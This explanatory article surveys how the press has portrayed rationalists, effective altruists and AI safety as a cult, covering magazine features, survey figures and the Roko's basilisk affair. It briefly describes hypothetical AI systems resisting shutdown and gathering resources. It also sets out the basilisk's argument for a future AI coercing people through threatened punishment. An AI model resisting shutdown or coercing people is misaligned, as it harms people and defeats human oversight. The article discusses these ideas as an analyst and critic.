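# Press portrayals of AI safety and the rationalist community as a cult

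## The people described and the word "cult" in news writing

Since about 2007, magazines, newspapers and technology sites have described rationalists, effective altruists and people who work on AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI from causing great harm) as a cult, a sect or a religion. The three groups overlap. Some of the articles were investigations of abuse or reports of killings. Others described unfamiliar beliefs and used religious language to explain why people hold them. Many of the people described reject the label, but some current and former members have told reporters that parts of community life are "cult-like".

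### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety

The rationalists are a community that formed around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who published the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, between 2006 and 2009. In 2009 he opened LessWrong, which is still their main forum. Rationalists try to notice their own biases and adjust their beliefs in proportion to the evidence, and many of them think advanced AI may destroy humanity. Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very popular work of fan fiction. A quarter of the 1,636 people who answered a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers had found the site through the story, according to a Harper's Magazine article quoted in Wikipedia's *Rationalist community*. The community's other well-known blog, Slate Star Codex, began in 2013, and its author replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021.

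The effective altruism (EA) movement got its name in 2011. Its adherents, influenced by philosophers such as Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, use evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Some focus on global health, others on farm animals or the survival of humanity, and part of the movement funds and staffs AI safety work. Members meet at conferences called EA Global.

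Two nonprofits in Berkeley, California, appear in much of the coverage. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a 2012 offshoot of MIRI, ran reasoning workshops that several reporters attended.

Much of this activity stems from the worry that people could lose the power to correct AI systems much more capable than themselves. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Training shapes the goals of such a system, rather than engineers writing them line by line, and nobody has a reliable way to check the result. If those goals differed even slightly from the intended ones, the argument goes, the system would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. MIRI had concluded by 2024 that human extinction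 is the default outcome of further development. Others in AI safety think extinction much less likely, but still far too likely to ignore, and some computer scientists regard the scenario as speculation that draws attention from harms AI does today. The concern has long since spread beyond Berkeley. In May 2023, hundreds of AI professors and the heads of major AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit.

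Outsiders have good reasons to treat the three groups as one. In the San Francisco Bay Area, their members have often shared employers, investors, houses and sometimes partners, as Ellen Huet reported in Bloomberg Businessweek in 2023. They have also shared patrons, including the technology investors Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Critics also group them under one name. *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper (Mathur, 2026), uses "TESCREAL", an acronym that the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined in 2023 for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

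Still, people in these groups distinguish between them. Huet noted that some rationalists do not consider themselves effective altruists, and vice versa. A writer who merges the groups may attribute the habits of a Berkeley group house to someone who gives to a malaria charity. The newsletter post *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) goes further than most and calls everyone in AI safety outside the rationalist core "a smokescreen" for it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the list of people who signed the 2023 statement.

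### What reporters and scholars mean by "cult"

Sociologists of religion once used "cult" as a technical term, typically for a group whose beliefs were new to its society, while a "sect" had split from an existing church. In ordinary use, "cult" now implies danger and manipulation, so many scholars prefer "new religious movement", which covers religious groups outside the mainstream that began in roughly the last 150 years.

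ReligionLink's *Reporting on new religious movements*, a guide for journalists, reports that most scholars and religion reporters want to stop using the word "cult". It objects to the word partly because readers who see it think they already know what goes on inside the group, and that association is almost impossible to undo. The guide also advises against "cultish" and "cult-like". It quotes a milder entry from the Associated Press's religion stylebook, which calls "cult" "a loaded term to be used with caution". Speakers at a 2022 meeting of the Religion News Association recommended that reporters instead describe a specific pattern of abuse or manipulation, while leaving former members free to say that they escaped a cult.

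To some reporters, "new religious movement" sounded like a euphemism. *The Rise and Fall of a Public Witch Hunt*, a journalist's account of the British debate, notes that the research body INFORM was recommending the term in place of "cult" in the same years that Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground and David Koresh led the Branch Davidians at Waco.

*Journalistic Bias Against New Religious Movements in Australia* (Richardson, 1996) describes how Kenja, a self-help therapy organisation, complained to the Australian Journalists Association about a Melbourne newspaper story that called it a cult. Richardson, a sociologist, testified at Kenja's request about how the word's meaning had changed, and cited experiments in which it had strongly influenced mock juries. The ethics panel found that the journalist had broken the rules by giving Kenja no chance to respond to the allegations. It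 imposed no penalty for "cult", which it considered ambiguous and without a clear negative connotation. Few scholars of religion would agree with the panel about the word, but its finding on the chance to respond is a useful standard, because anyone can check whether a story includes a reply.

For a reporter writing about rationalists, the advice to describe conduct works better than the term "new religious movement." The reporter can follow that advice without first deciding what kind of group this is. The term would not solve the problem, because rationalists do not regard themselves as a religion.

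### How the label enters a story

The word "cult" is most visible in headlines. In June 2026, prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents in 2022. The press associates her with the Zizians, its name for a group around the blogger Ziz LaSota that broke with the rationalists and that authorities have linked to several killings. *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged* (Barmann, 2026), published on the San Francisco news site SFist, uses "cult" in its headline but "cultlike group" in its first sentence. Editors write the headlines at many publications, so a reporter may not have chosen the stronger wording, but the outlet is still responsible for it.

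A news outlet is just as responsible for what its reporters write in their own voice. Ramer (2026), in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, reported the same charge for the Associated Press and used "cultlike" as plain description, without attributing it to anyone. The suffix softens "cult", which the agency's stylebook warns about, but probably few readers notice the difference. "Alleged" can mislead in a similar way. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, covered LaSota's decision to act as her own lawyer in a gun case. In its summary of the story, the Baltimore Banner calls LaSota the "alleged leader" of "a cultlike group". "Alleged" qualifies only her leadership, so the description of the group is presented as fact.

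A newspaper and the source it quotes are responsible for different things. In August 2025 Cade Metz of the New York Times quoted the religion scholar Greg Epstein on the rationalists' money and influence. Epstein asked "how much more cult-y does it have to be" before it counts as a cult. Epstein is responsible for that judgement, and the newspaper is responsible for choosing him, for quoting him accurately and for what it printed beside the quotation, including any reply.

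It matters who makes a comparison. The Boston Globe and the New York Times have both compared the Zizians to the Manson Family, the California group whose members committed a series of murders in 1969. A newspaper is responsible for a comparison it makes in its own voice. The comparison of the Zizians' beliefs to those of a doomsday cult came from Anna Salamon, the head of CFAR, a rationalist speaking about people who had turned against her organisation.

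Religious vocabulary can suggest that a group is a cult without using the word. Metz's article ran under the headline "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a personal essay, has sections titled "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". The writer and publisher are responsible for such language, but the people described can do little about it, because they can't demand a correction to a metaphor like "apostle".

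### Research on the coverage of new religious movements

Sociologists began counting these habits long before the press covered LessWrong. The best-known American study is *Categorization of New Religious Movements in American Print Media* (van Driel and Richardson, 1988), part of a larger project on four big-city newspapers and several weeklies. Cole (1988) repeated the method on British publications in *An introduction*, a Durham University thesis, and compared the two countries' results.

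The American sample contained 1,655 items. Their tone was neutral overall but became sharply more negative in 1976. "Brainwashing" appeared in 21 per cent of items, and reporters printed about ten unfavourable quotations for every seven favourable ones. Only two reports were based on a social-scientific study.

Cole's British sample covered The Times, The Sunday Times, the Daily Mail and the magazine New Society from 1975 to 1985. It had 665 items on new religious movements and about a hundred on older minorities such as the Salvation Army and the Jehovah's Witnesses. Five per cent of the items on new movements were positive, against 30 per cent for the older groups. Journalists used "cult" 213 times, "sect" 175 times and "new religion" four times for the new movements. They never called the older groups cults. Unfavourable quotations made up 82 per cent of the total, partly because of whom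 the journalists quoted. For every three quotations from members, Cole counted 31 from members' parents, 28 from politicians and officials and 22 from former members.

Slightly more than half the British items on new movements were neutral or better, including 85 per cent of those on the Hare Krishnas. Much of the negativity came from reports on the Unification Church, which took up about 70 per cent of the coverage. The church had sued the Daily Mail for libel over a 1978 article that accused it of brainwashing young people and breaking up families. It lost, and the trial kept the subject in the news for months. Hostile coverage is therefore not necessarily false, and counting items by tone does not measure their accuracy. Cole's results suggest how one group with a court case can shape the public image of many others, which is a risk when the Zizians are used to represent rationalists generally.

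Scholars disagree about what causes negative coverage of new religions. Wright (1997), in *Media Coverage of Unconventional Religion*, accepted that abuses occur in some of these groups but argued that "the assumption of misdeed is the norm among news reporters". He looked for the sources of bias in both the wider culture and the way newsrooms work. His paper is an overview and offers no new count. It opened a journal issue whose contributors were mostly strongly critical of the press, according to Cimino (1998) in *Findings & Footnotes*. Some evidence points to reporters' lack of knowledge. Richardson describes Deborah Selway's interviews with eight of the nine regular religion writers on Australia's main newspapers. Several admitted that their coverage suffered because they knew too little about minority religions, yet most had no worries about reporting on them.

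*An Analysis of Print Media Reporting of Established Religions* (Griffin, 2004) examined 720 articles published in the Sunday editions of three American newspapers between 1998 and 2003. The newspapers consistently used pejorative terms for new religious movements and mostly favourable or neutral terms for established religions. But the great majority of the negative terms for individual believers described members of particular established religions.

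In *Past the Pejorative* (2023), Deslippe analysed how 25 American newspapers used the word "cult" through the 1990s. Most uses did not refer to a religious group. Those that did usually referred to one of a very small number of groups that shared several characteristics. Deslippe concluded that the word has a range of meanings and that scholars are wrong to treat it only as an insult. This range matters for the rationalists because a reader can think of Jonestown when a writer calls a blogger's following a "cult" in the sense of a cult film.

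None of this research covers rationalists, effective altruists or AI safety, but it suggests checking who the articles quote, whether they include a reply from the people described, and how much of the portrayal comes from one court case.

### The coverage from 2007 to December 2026

- **2007–2016:** Magazine writers make first visits to Yudkowsky's institute and to CFAR, and technology sites take up Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew of it and did not help create it.
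- **2017–2019:** Longer treatments appear, among them the essay "Simulating Religion" in the magazine Plough and Tom Chivers's book *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*.
- **2020–2021:** The New York Times and the author of Slate Star Codex clash over a planned article, which the paper publishes in February 2021.
- **2022–2024:** The collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder funded effective altruism, brings harsher scrutiny; Huet investigates abuse, and "doomer" spreads as a label for people who think AI may well destroy humanity.
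- **January 2025–August 2026:** Killings linked to the Zizians, and the prosecutions that follow, carry "cult" and "cultlike" into crime reporting.
- **September–December 2026:** After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September, essays and newsletters turn the label on AI safety as a whole, while court reports on LaSota continue.

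## First-visit magazine features, 2007–2016

Most reporters who wrote about rationalists at length in these early years were meeting them for the first time. The articles typically follow the reporter, a stranger, into a party, conference or workshop. Much of each article describes what anyone would notice in the first hour, such as faces, clothes, food, private vocabulary and who lives with whom. The case for worrying about AI gets a few paragraphs, which usually include a scientist who doubts it.

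A visitor can be a good observer, because members stop noticing their own habits. But many readers will judge the argument together with the eye twitch and the smoothie recipe, and details like these can suggest a sect just as religious vocabulary can.

### Kurzweil and the "rapture of the geeks"

The religious vocabulary is older than LessWrong. Writers first used it for believers in the singularity, the predicted moment when machines more intelligent than people start improving themselves and the future becomes impossible to foresee. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised the idea in a 2005 book, and in 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on it. The magazine's *Waiting for the Rapture* placed the hope of uploading minds into computers in the long history of attempts to escape death. It referred to the "creed of the singularitarians" and repeated an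 existing joke, "the rapture of the geeks".

The science journalist John Horgan called a long New York Times feature on Kurzweil and his admirers a puff piece. The feature, apparently the one by Ashlee Vance that the Buddhist magazine Tricycle quoted, was about people who expected to merge with machines and escape old age and death. In *Singularity Schtick*, a blog post for Scientific American, Horgan wrote of the "Singularity" cult and added in brackets that the term was his and not the newspaper's, a distinction few later writers have made as clearly.

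Horgan had also mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. Their 2008 video interview went badly as a result, as Horgan admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. It was an easy mistake for a newcomer to make, since Kurzweil had joined the board of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then known. But the two men disagreed about the main point, which was where technical progress would lead. Kurzweil expected it to bring a splendid future more or less by itself, while Yudkowsky feared it would end in catastrophe unless someone intervened, and used to challenge Kurzweil from the audience at futurist meetings. The "Rapture" joke, though fair about Kurzweil's forecast, therefore fits Yudkowsky's warning badly.

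*The Intelligent Universe*, published in the summer 2010 issue of the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve, covers the fourth Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, held in New York in autumn 2009. The reporter spoke mostly to people in the hallway and on the pavement outside, including Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, and Ben Goertzel, one of its researchers, who said he would not hesitate to annihilate himself "in favour of some amazing superbeing". The reporter also went to a rival event in the back room of a bar, where the futurist Jamais Cascio complained that many singularity enthusiasts "dislike being human".

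The article mentions T-shirts, some of them reading "Homo Sapiens Siliconis", but it is mostly about ideas and politics. People at the institute argued that a machine with good values would keep them, just as Gandhi would have refused a pill that turned him into a killer. The reporter answered that Gandhi would not be choosing the machine's values. The people more likely to choose them were Kurzweil, who advised the US Defense Department, and the institute's libertarian backer Peter Thiel, whom the reporter accused of xenophobia. The reporter concluded that the singularity attracted people because it offered a purpose for human life, which science had long since stopped trying to supply.

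Maisonneuve never used the word "cult", and used "messianic" only once, in a list of critics' charges. It gave Giulio Prisco, an Italian trained as a physicist who had flown in to support the summit, space to answer those critics. He could accept being told that the singularity was impossible or undesirable, but the suggestion that he was a naive science-fiction fan who knew nothing about politics angered him.

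Ari Schulman covered the same summit for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, and found it "rather conventional". The blog post *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) quotes his description of dry talks and PowerPoint slides that ran almost exactly to schedule. He also thought many people were most excited during the breaks. An accurate article could therefore make the summit seem stranger by focusing on the breaks instead of the talks.

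### The Observer's party and The Verge's summit

In July 2012 the New York Observer, a weekly newspaper, ran a cover story on LessWrong's New York circle, Nitasha Tiku's "Faith, Hope, and Singularity: Entering the Matrix with New York's Futurist Set". Tiku had been to one of the group's parties and wrote about its members' sex lives and their habit of cuddling in piles. She called Yudkowsky messianic, gave his IQ as 143 and pointed readers to his dating profile. Both the headline and the word "messianic" had religious connotations.

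Readers argued about the article at length in a LessWrong thread of the same name, *Faith, Hope, and Singularity*. The member who started the thread said the groups he knew in Toronto and Waterloo were nothing like what the article described. Another said the same of London and Edinburgh, but thought the article was close to how a tabloid would portray the Berkeley community. Yudkowsky's side treated the article as tabloid trolling, and for a time the thread did not link to it.

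Others were surprised at how favorably the article portrayed them. One called it "exceptionally nice for a hit piece on us by a gossip rag". Another pointed out that almost nothing in it was false, and thought this remarkable in a light feature about such an odd subject. These readers did not really contradict the angry ones, who objected to seeing their private lives on a newspaper's front page, whether or not the details were accurate.

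A more serious complaint was about how Tiku reported the story. According to one commenter, the party was private, announced on a semi-public mailing list, and Tiku talked to guests without telling them she was a reporter. If this account, which gives only the guests' side, is right, people who thought they were chatting with another guest had no chance to decide what they wanted printed.

Some members thought the article had exposed a real problem. One donor said he gave to the institute despite its members' "evangelical polyamory", which made the community look even more like a "phyg". Members used this word, which is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet, so that search engines would not connect their site with cults. A second commenter replied that Yudkowsky's openness counted in his favour, because a cult leader would have kept such things secret. A third argued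 that anyone who sets up as an expert on ethics and rationality should expect people to look at how they live. Another reader of *Faith, Hope, and Singularity* was most struck that a billionaire had paid for much of Yudkowsky's work. This funding belonged in the story more clearly than the cuddling did, because it concerned money and influence.

The Verge, a technology site, sent a reporter to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in October 2012 and published the story under a headline about the "rapture of the nerds". Lifeboat Foundation's *Circa 2012* reproduces what appears to be the opening scene. Engineers from Google and IBM, hedge fund analysts and defence contractors sit "in rapt attention" in the city's Masonic Temple. Julia Galef, the president of CFAR, stands on stage in front of a huge image from *Blade Runner* of a naked, bloodstained android holding a dove. The reporter did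 not need to invent this atmosphere, since the organisers chose the hall and Galef chose the image.

The Verge used the word "cult" only to say that its reporter did not leave the weekend thinking the institute was "some kind of apocalyptic cult". A LessWrong reader wondered how many people would remember, a week later, that the sentence had contained the word "didn't". He had a point, because readers can see from a denial which comparison the reporter had in mind. Other lines in the article encouraged the same comparison. One man at his first summit called Kurzweil's entrance "a Jesus moment", and the reporter concluded that "making a religion of rationality" could lead very smart people to insane-sounding ideas.

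The reporter also wrote that the institute used fear to win support. That would be a serious charge if the fundraisers did not believe their own warnings. But an organisation that sincerely expects a catastrophe will also talk about it when raising money, as climate charities do, so readers cannot tell from a frightening appeal alone whether the organisation is sincere. One LessWrong reader found no factual errors in the piece. Another alleged that several quotations had been made up or attributed to the wrong person, though a single comment is thin evidence for that.

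### Harper's at MIRI and CFAR

Sam Frank had much closer access. For *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), a feature of about 8,500 words in Harper's Magazine, he interviewed Yudkowsky at MIRI's office, slept and ate at a CFAR workshop over a long weekend in Berkeley, and attended a self-improvement event in a Silicon Valley mansion. He came to the community through Vassar, who later became a controversial figure in it. Vassar had walked up to him in a lobby at a 2013 conference on immortality and, without introducing himself, begun to explain how he would save the world.

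Frank writes about himself in the article, describing his years at socialist summer camp, his arrest during the Occupy Wall Street protests and his first attempt to read LessWrong, which seemed to him "written as if for aliens". A later blog post, *Call Them Rationalists*, argues that he uses this personal material to win the reader's trust. Readers also learn his politics from it, so they can allow for a democratic socialist's reaction to a roomful of people who mostly found politics upsetting.

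Frank observes physical details closely. He notes that Vassar's eyelid twitches and his jacket is slightly too big, and that Yudkowsky grimaces "as if not quite in control of his face". He gives the argument about AI roughly three paragraphs. In one, he describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine built to make paperclips, which takes people apart for their atoms because it is indifferent to them. He then adds, correctly for the time, that AI researchers did not agree that an intelligence explosion was possible, or that a team of rationalists would be the best defence against one.

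Harper's reported details that could suggest a cult, but it did not call MIRI or CFAR one. A CFAR founder, in tears, ended the workshop with a speech about staying on "this path". A participant's note on the wall read "There are other people who think like me. I am not alone." At the party afterwards, someone had put a joke label, "very addictive, very mind-altering", above a stack of copies of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and a gentler joke label hung by the beer cooler. Frank described no pressure to stay, give money or break with outsiders. His roommate, a Google scientist who had come on a whim, felt free to tell a reporter that there was something "a little weird" about it.

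Frank judged the community in political terms. He enjoyed the company and saw "a genuine interest in new ideas", but he found CFAR insular and obsessed with productivity. He gently challenged Vassar's elitism and considered rationalism a failure of the imagination. He was more hopeful about Ethereum, then an unreleased computer network for running contracts without a middleman, because he thought ordinary people might use it to govern themselves.

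On LessWrong, opinions of the article ranged from "best article I've seen about this subculture yet" to a charge of near character assassination. One reader pointed out that a reporter could have made Alan Turing look ridiculous in the same way, by describing his stammer, yellow teeth and dirty fingernails. Another noticed that the roommate's remark comes just before "I walked outside for air", which makes the remark read like the author's own conclusion. Someone else was relieved that Roko's basilisk, the subject of a Slate article in 2014, appeared only in a list of jargon.

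Frank joined the discussion and said that he had not written the headlines, but he accepted that readers would see them first and judge his intentions by them. The cover read "Power and Paranoia in Silicon Valley", and the subtitle was "Among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley". Frank said that he did not consider these groups at all typical of Silicon Valley, and that a passage on ordinary start-up culture had been cut in editing. He also explained that by calling CFAR "overhygienic" he had meant the group's fussiness about how people reason. At least one reader had taken the word literally and indignantly defended the use of hand sanitiser at a retreat where forty people shared food.

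CFAR went on attracting reporters, and the New York Times Magazine published a feature on it in 2016.

### One survey, two portraits

Frank also devoted two paragraphs of his Harper's article to the results of LessWrong's 2013 annual survey, which 1,636 people answered. Every figure in them can be traced to the published results, so the passage is useful for examining how the choice of figures affects a portrayal. The table compares some of the figures the magazine printed with others from the same survey that it left out.

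| Answer | People | Share of 1,636 | In the Harper's passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1,453 | 88.8% | Yes |
| Straight | 1,287 | 78.7% | Yes |
| Liberal | 580 | 35.5% | No |
| Socialist | 502 | 30.7% | No |
| Libertarian | 437 | 26.7% | No |
| Conservative | 64 | 3.9% | No |
| Futarchist | 42 | 2.6% | Yes |
| Reactionary | 40 | 2.4% | Yes, without the percentage |

Futarchists want prediction markets to choose government policies. They and the reactionaries number 82, or 5.0 per cent of the sample, and are the only political groups the passage counts. It leaves out the 1,082 liberals and socialists, who make up 66.1 per cent. The reactionaries get by far the longest description, ranging from ethnonationalists and "scientific racists" to people who would like to live under a gold-seeking alien named Fnargl. Frank never claimed that they were numerous, and forty reactionaries in a community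 with rich patrons may well deserve a reporter's attention. But socialists outnumbered libertarians, which readers would be unlikely to guess from the passage and its headline about "apocalyptic libertarians".

A LessWrong reader objected that the wording "78.7% were straight", placed right after the figure for men, makes the group sound uniformly straight when it was less so than the general population. The reader suggested saying instead that 21.3 per cent were not straight. That slightly overstates the share, because 19 of those 349 people had skipped the question. The other 330 are 20.2 per cent of the sample, still several times the share that American polls were finding among adults. *2014 Survey Results* reports a similar result for the next year's survey, in which 75.4 per cent of 1,503 people were straight.

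The magazine printed two figures without necessary qualifications. The average IQ of 138.2 covers only the 506 people, fewer than a third of the sample, who knew a score and chose to report it. The figure of 88.8 per cent "men" comes from a question about sex. On a separate question about gender, 1,406 people, or 85.9 per cent, said they were men.

Other figures from the same survey, as accurate as those in Harper's, make the group look like a fairly ordinary internet forum. Two thirds of these readers were liberals or socialists, and fewer than one in 25 were conservative. More of them named an engineered pandemic (374) than hostile AI (233) as the catastrophe most likely to kill most of humanity. Four in five had no contact with other members in person, and only 105 had attended a full CFAR workshop. This selection would also mislead, since it leaves out how heavily male the group was.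 Frank did print the ranking of catastrophes, with AI in third place.

The figure for in-person contact is a problem for all first-visit features, because a reporter who spends a weekend at a workshop meets the most committed few per cent and can easily describe them as if they were the readership. But those few ran the institutions and spent the donations, so they were worth visiting. A feature becomes misleading when the reporter switches from one group to the other without telling the reader.

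### The New Yorker in Oxford

In November 2015 the New Yorker profiled Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had introduced a wide audience to the argument about dangerous AI the year before. Khatchadourian (2015) visited Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute for *The Doomsday Invention* and talked to him, his colleague Anders Sandberg and a friend from his student days. He watched Bostrom open the front door with his elbow, shop for vegetables and blend them into the "elixir" he drank for lunch. Bostrom also chewed nicotine gum, avoided handshakes, played audiobooks at two or three times normal speed and kept fourteen lamps in his office.

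These are the same kinds of detail as in Harper's, but they make a different impression. Yudkowsky comes across as ill at ease in his body, and Bostrom as a thinker with no time to waste. This is probably partly because of their standing. Bostrom had a post at Oxford and praise from Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, whereas Yudkowsky had left school before the age of fourteen or so and taught himself. The order of the article also helps. Khatchadourian explains the argument and reports who accepts and who rejects it before Bostrom arrives, so readers already know the idea when they read about the blender.

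Religious language appears from the start. The first part is titled "Omens", and Bostrom is described as having "the status of a sage" in Silicon Valley. The direct comparison with religion comes from a critic, the technologist Jaron Lanier, who told Khatchadourian that the dispute only looked like one about technology. "It is really about religion," he said, and about people using an "end-of-days scenario" to cope with the human condition. Lanier may have been right about why some people found the idea attractive, but people can hold a true belief for comforting reasons, so their motives have no bearing on whether a machine could escape human control.

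The article's other sceptics did address the technology. One leading researcher said he did not worry about dangerous AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Khatchadourian observed that the people who saw no problem tended to work in AI, and that AI systems could then barely guide a robot through a door. This was a fair summary of the field in 2015, but it was out of date by the 2023 statement on extinction.

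The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that shared Bostrom's concerns and had organised a conference on AI safety that January, called the profile "a highly recommended read" in *Will Artificial Intelligence Bring Us Utopia or Dystopia* (2015) and noted happily that it quoted the institute's own Max Tegmark. Bostrom's institute closed on 16 April 2024 (Ough, 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*).

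## Roko's basilisk in the press

A LessWrong member called Roko posted the thought experiment now known as Roko's basilisk in July 2010. Yudkowsky deleted it within hours and banned the subject from the site for about five years, so the site's critics published the main account of it. Journalists, who could cover the story without visiting anyone, often repeated it as something rationalists believed.

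### The argument and the objections to it

Roko's post was a dense essay on how much altruists should sacrifice for their cause. It concerned an AI that works as its designers hoped. Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. Roko argued that even this AI might do something horrible. The argument needs each of these steps:

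1. People eventually build a superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's values.
2. An earlier start would have served those values better, because about 150,000 people die every day and the AI could have saved them.
3. The AI adds up harms and benefits, and will make a few people suffer if that saves many more.
4. Some people alive today can predict the AI's behaviour well enough for a future punishment to influence what they do now.
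5. The AI therefore commits itself to punishing people who knew about the risk of human extinction and gave too little money to reduce it.
6. Once it exists, the AI keeps that commitment. If the people have died, it punishes accurate simulations of them.
7. People today care about those simulations as they care about themselves.

The fourth step is the strangest, since a future punishment can't cause anything in the past. For this step, Roko relied on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposed solution to a puzzle about cooperation. The wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, explains the puzzle with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing),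 so standard causal decision theory recommends defecting.

But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Under timeless decision theory, a player chooses as if settling what every copy of the same reasoning will do. Roko extended this to players who live at different times. If a person in 2010 can accurately model a future AI, the AI's policy of punishment is already part of that person's reasoning.

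The standard objection is that an AI that already exists gains nothing by carrying out the threat, because punishment would waste resources and could not change past donations. An AI that followed causal decision theory would therefore not punish anyone, and anyone who could predict its behaviour would know that. Timeless decision theory weakens this objection, because the reasoning that lets two copies of an agent cooperate also seems to let one player blackmail another.

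Yudkowsky gave further objections on Reddit in 2014. He argued that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never used resources to punish them. He wrote that nobody on Earth has the detailed knowledge of the AI needed to rule out such a bluff. He also argued that the AI has no reason to try blackmailing a person who firmly ignores blackmail.

Another objection comes from the debate over Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so much greater than what they would give up. A different god might punish that belief, just as a different AI might punish the people who had obeyed Roko's. Roko accepted this comparison in 2020, according to RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki critical of LessWrong. Its article *Roko's basilisk* lists a dozen assumptions behind Roko's argument and points out that every added condition makes it less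 probable.

Most later versions omit two features of Roko's original post. He reserved the punishment for donors, imagining a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those already trying to help and a good future for people who were ignoring the problem. He also drew the opposite conclusion from the one usually attributed to him. Since an AI built to Yudkowsky's design might behave like this, he wanted a design that could not use such threats.

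### The deletion and what Yudkowsky feared

Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute had already worried about the scenario enough to have terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky quoted that sentence in his reply, called Roko an idiot and told him, in capitals, not to think about blackmailing superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive. He said he was banning the post because it might give people "horrible nightmares" and might give distant superintelligences a reason to carry out their blackmail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking about them in that much detail knew the necessary details, and was not sure that he knew them himself.

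Within four hours Yudkowsky had deleted the post and all the comments. His notice said the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything else in it was false. Roko deleted his other contributions and left. He came back briefly that December and wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

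In 2014 Yudkowsky said he had never thought Roko was right that a friendly AI would torture people. He said he had been shocked that Roko would publish an idea Roko himself believed was harmful, and had worried that some variant of it might work. Yudkowsky had an interest in the matter and was recalling it four years later, but his 2010 reply partly supports his account. In it he suggested that a friendly AI should cancel out the effects of blackmail, which would be odd if he expected the friendly AI to be the blackmailer.

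In the same reply, Yudkowsky also took some danger seriously, writing that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". A journalist could accurately report that he thought it might be dangerous to discuss such threats. Nothing he wrote supports the claim that he expected Roko's AI to exist and torture people.

Later writers confused who had said what. IFLScience, a popular science site, printed Roko's sentence about the nightmares as if it were Yudkowsky's, which made the forum's founder seem to confirm them. RationalWiki's *LessWrong* said that readers had nightmares after seeing the post, but Roko had described one person who had them before he published it. Yudkowsky's deletion notice does mention harm to "some readers", but there is no source for the claim that several had nightmares.

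### From RationalWiki to Slate and Business Insider

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's page on LessWrong. The editor mocked the idea that Yudkowsky was protecting people from an evil thought, and wrote, "Yes they really do believe that." The evidence for this belief was Yudkowsky's reaction. RationalWiki later gave the basilisk its own article, partly because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing the editors for help with an idea they could not discuss on LessWrong.

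By 2021 that article was more careful than the 2010 passage. It acknowledged that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky considered the basilisk true, though it said both accepted nearly all of its premises. It also included arguments to calm frightened readers, which few news articles did. But it still introduced the basilisk as a reason to fund AI development, and told readers the idea would make more sense if they replaced "artificial intelligence" with "God".

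RationalWiki's wording spread along with the story. On 15 June 2014, a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), opened with RationalWiki's sentences about "serious psychological distress" and members trying to erase evidence of themselves so that no AI could reconstruct them.

A month later, on 17 July, Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach correctly told readers that the basilisk was unlikely ever to exist, and that Yudkowsky had banned the subject because he considered the idea dangerous, whether or not the AI was real. He then wrote that "at least some of the LessWrong members" believed all the premises, which made the basilisk "quite literally forbidden knowledge". He also quoted a friend's suggestion that believing in it might be a "referendum on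 autism".

Slate's claim that at least some LessWrong members took Roko's basilisk seriously is modest and probably true. But the LessWrong wiki's editors found that neither Slate nor the outlets that repeated the claim had offered any evidence except the site's moderation. Readers who learned that the forum had banned the idea could easily assume that its members were afraid of it.

In August 2014 Business Insider gave the moral of the thought experiment as "You better help the robots make the world a better place", or they will kill you. Roko's AI punished people for giving too little to a cause they already supported. Business Insider changed this to a threat of death against everyone, with obedience as the lesson.

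Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong member, answered these articles on 5 October 2015, when the site lifted its ban and published its own account. He made three main points. First, other members had promptly rejected Roko's argument. Second, Roko had never used it to raise money, and in the original discussion had sided with an imagined mob storming the institute with pitchforks. Third, philosophers and computer scientists were actively debating the underlying question of how rational agents should make commitments, though readers of Slate would not have guessed this.

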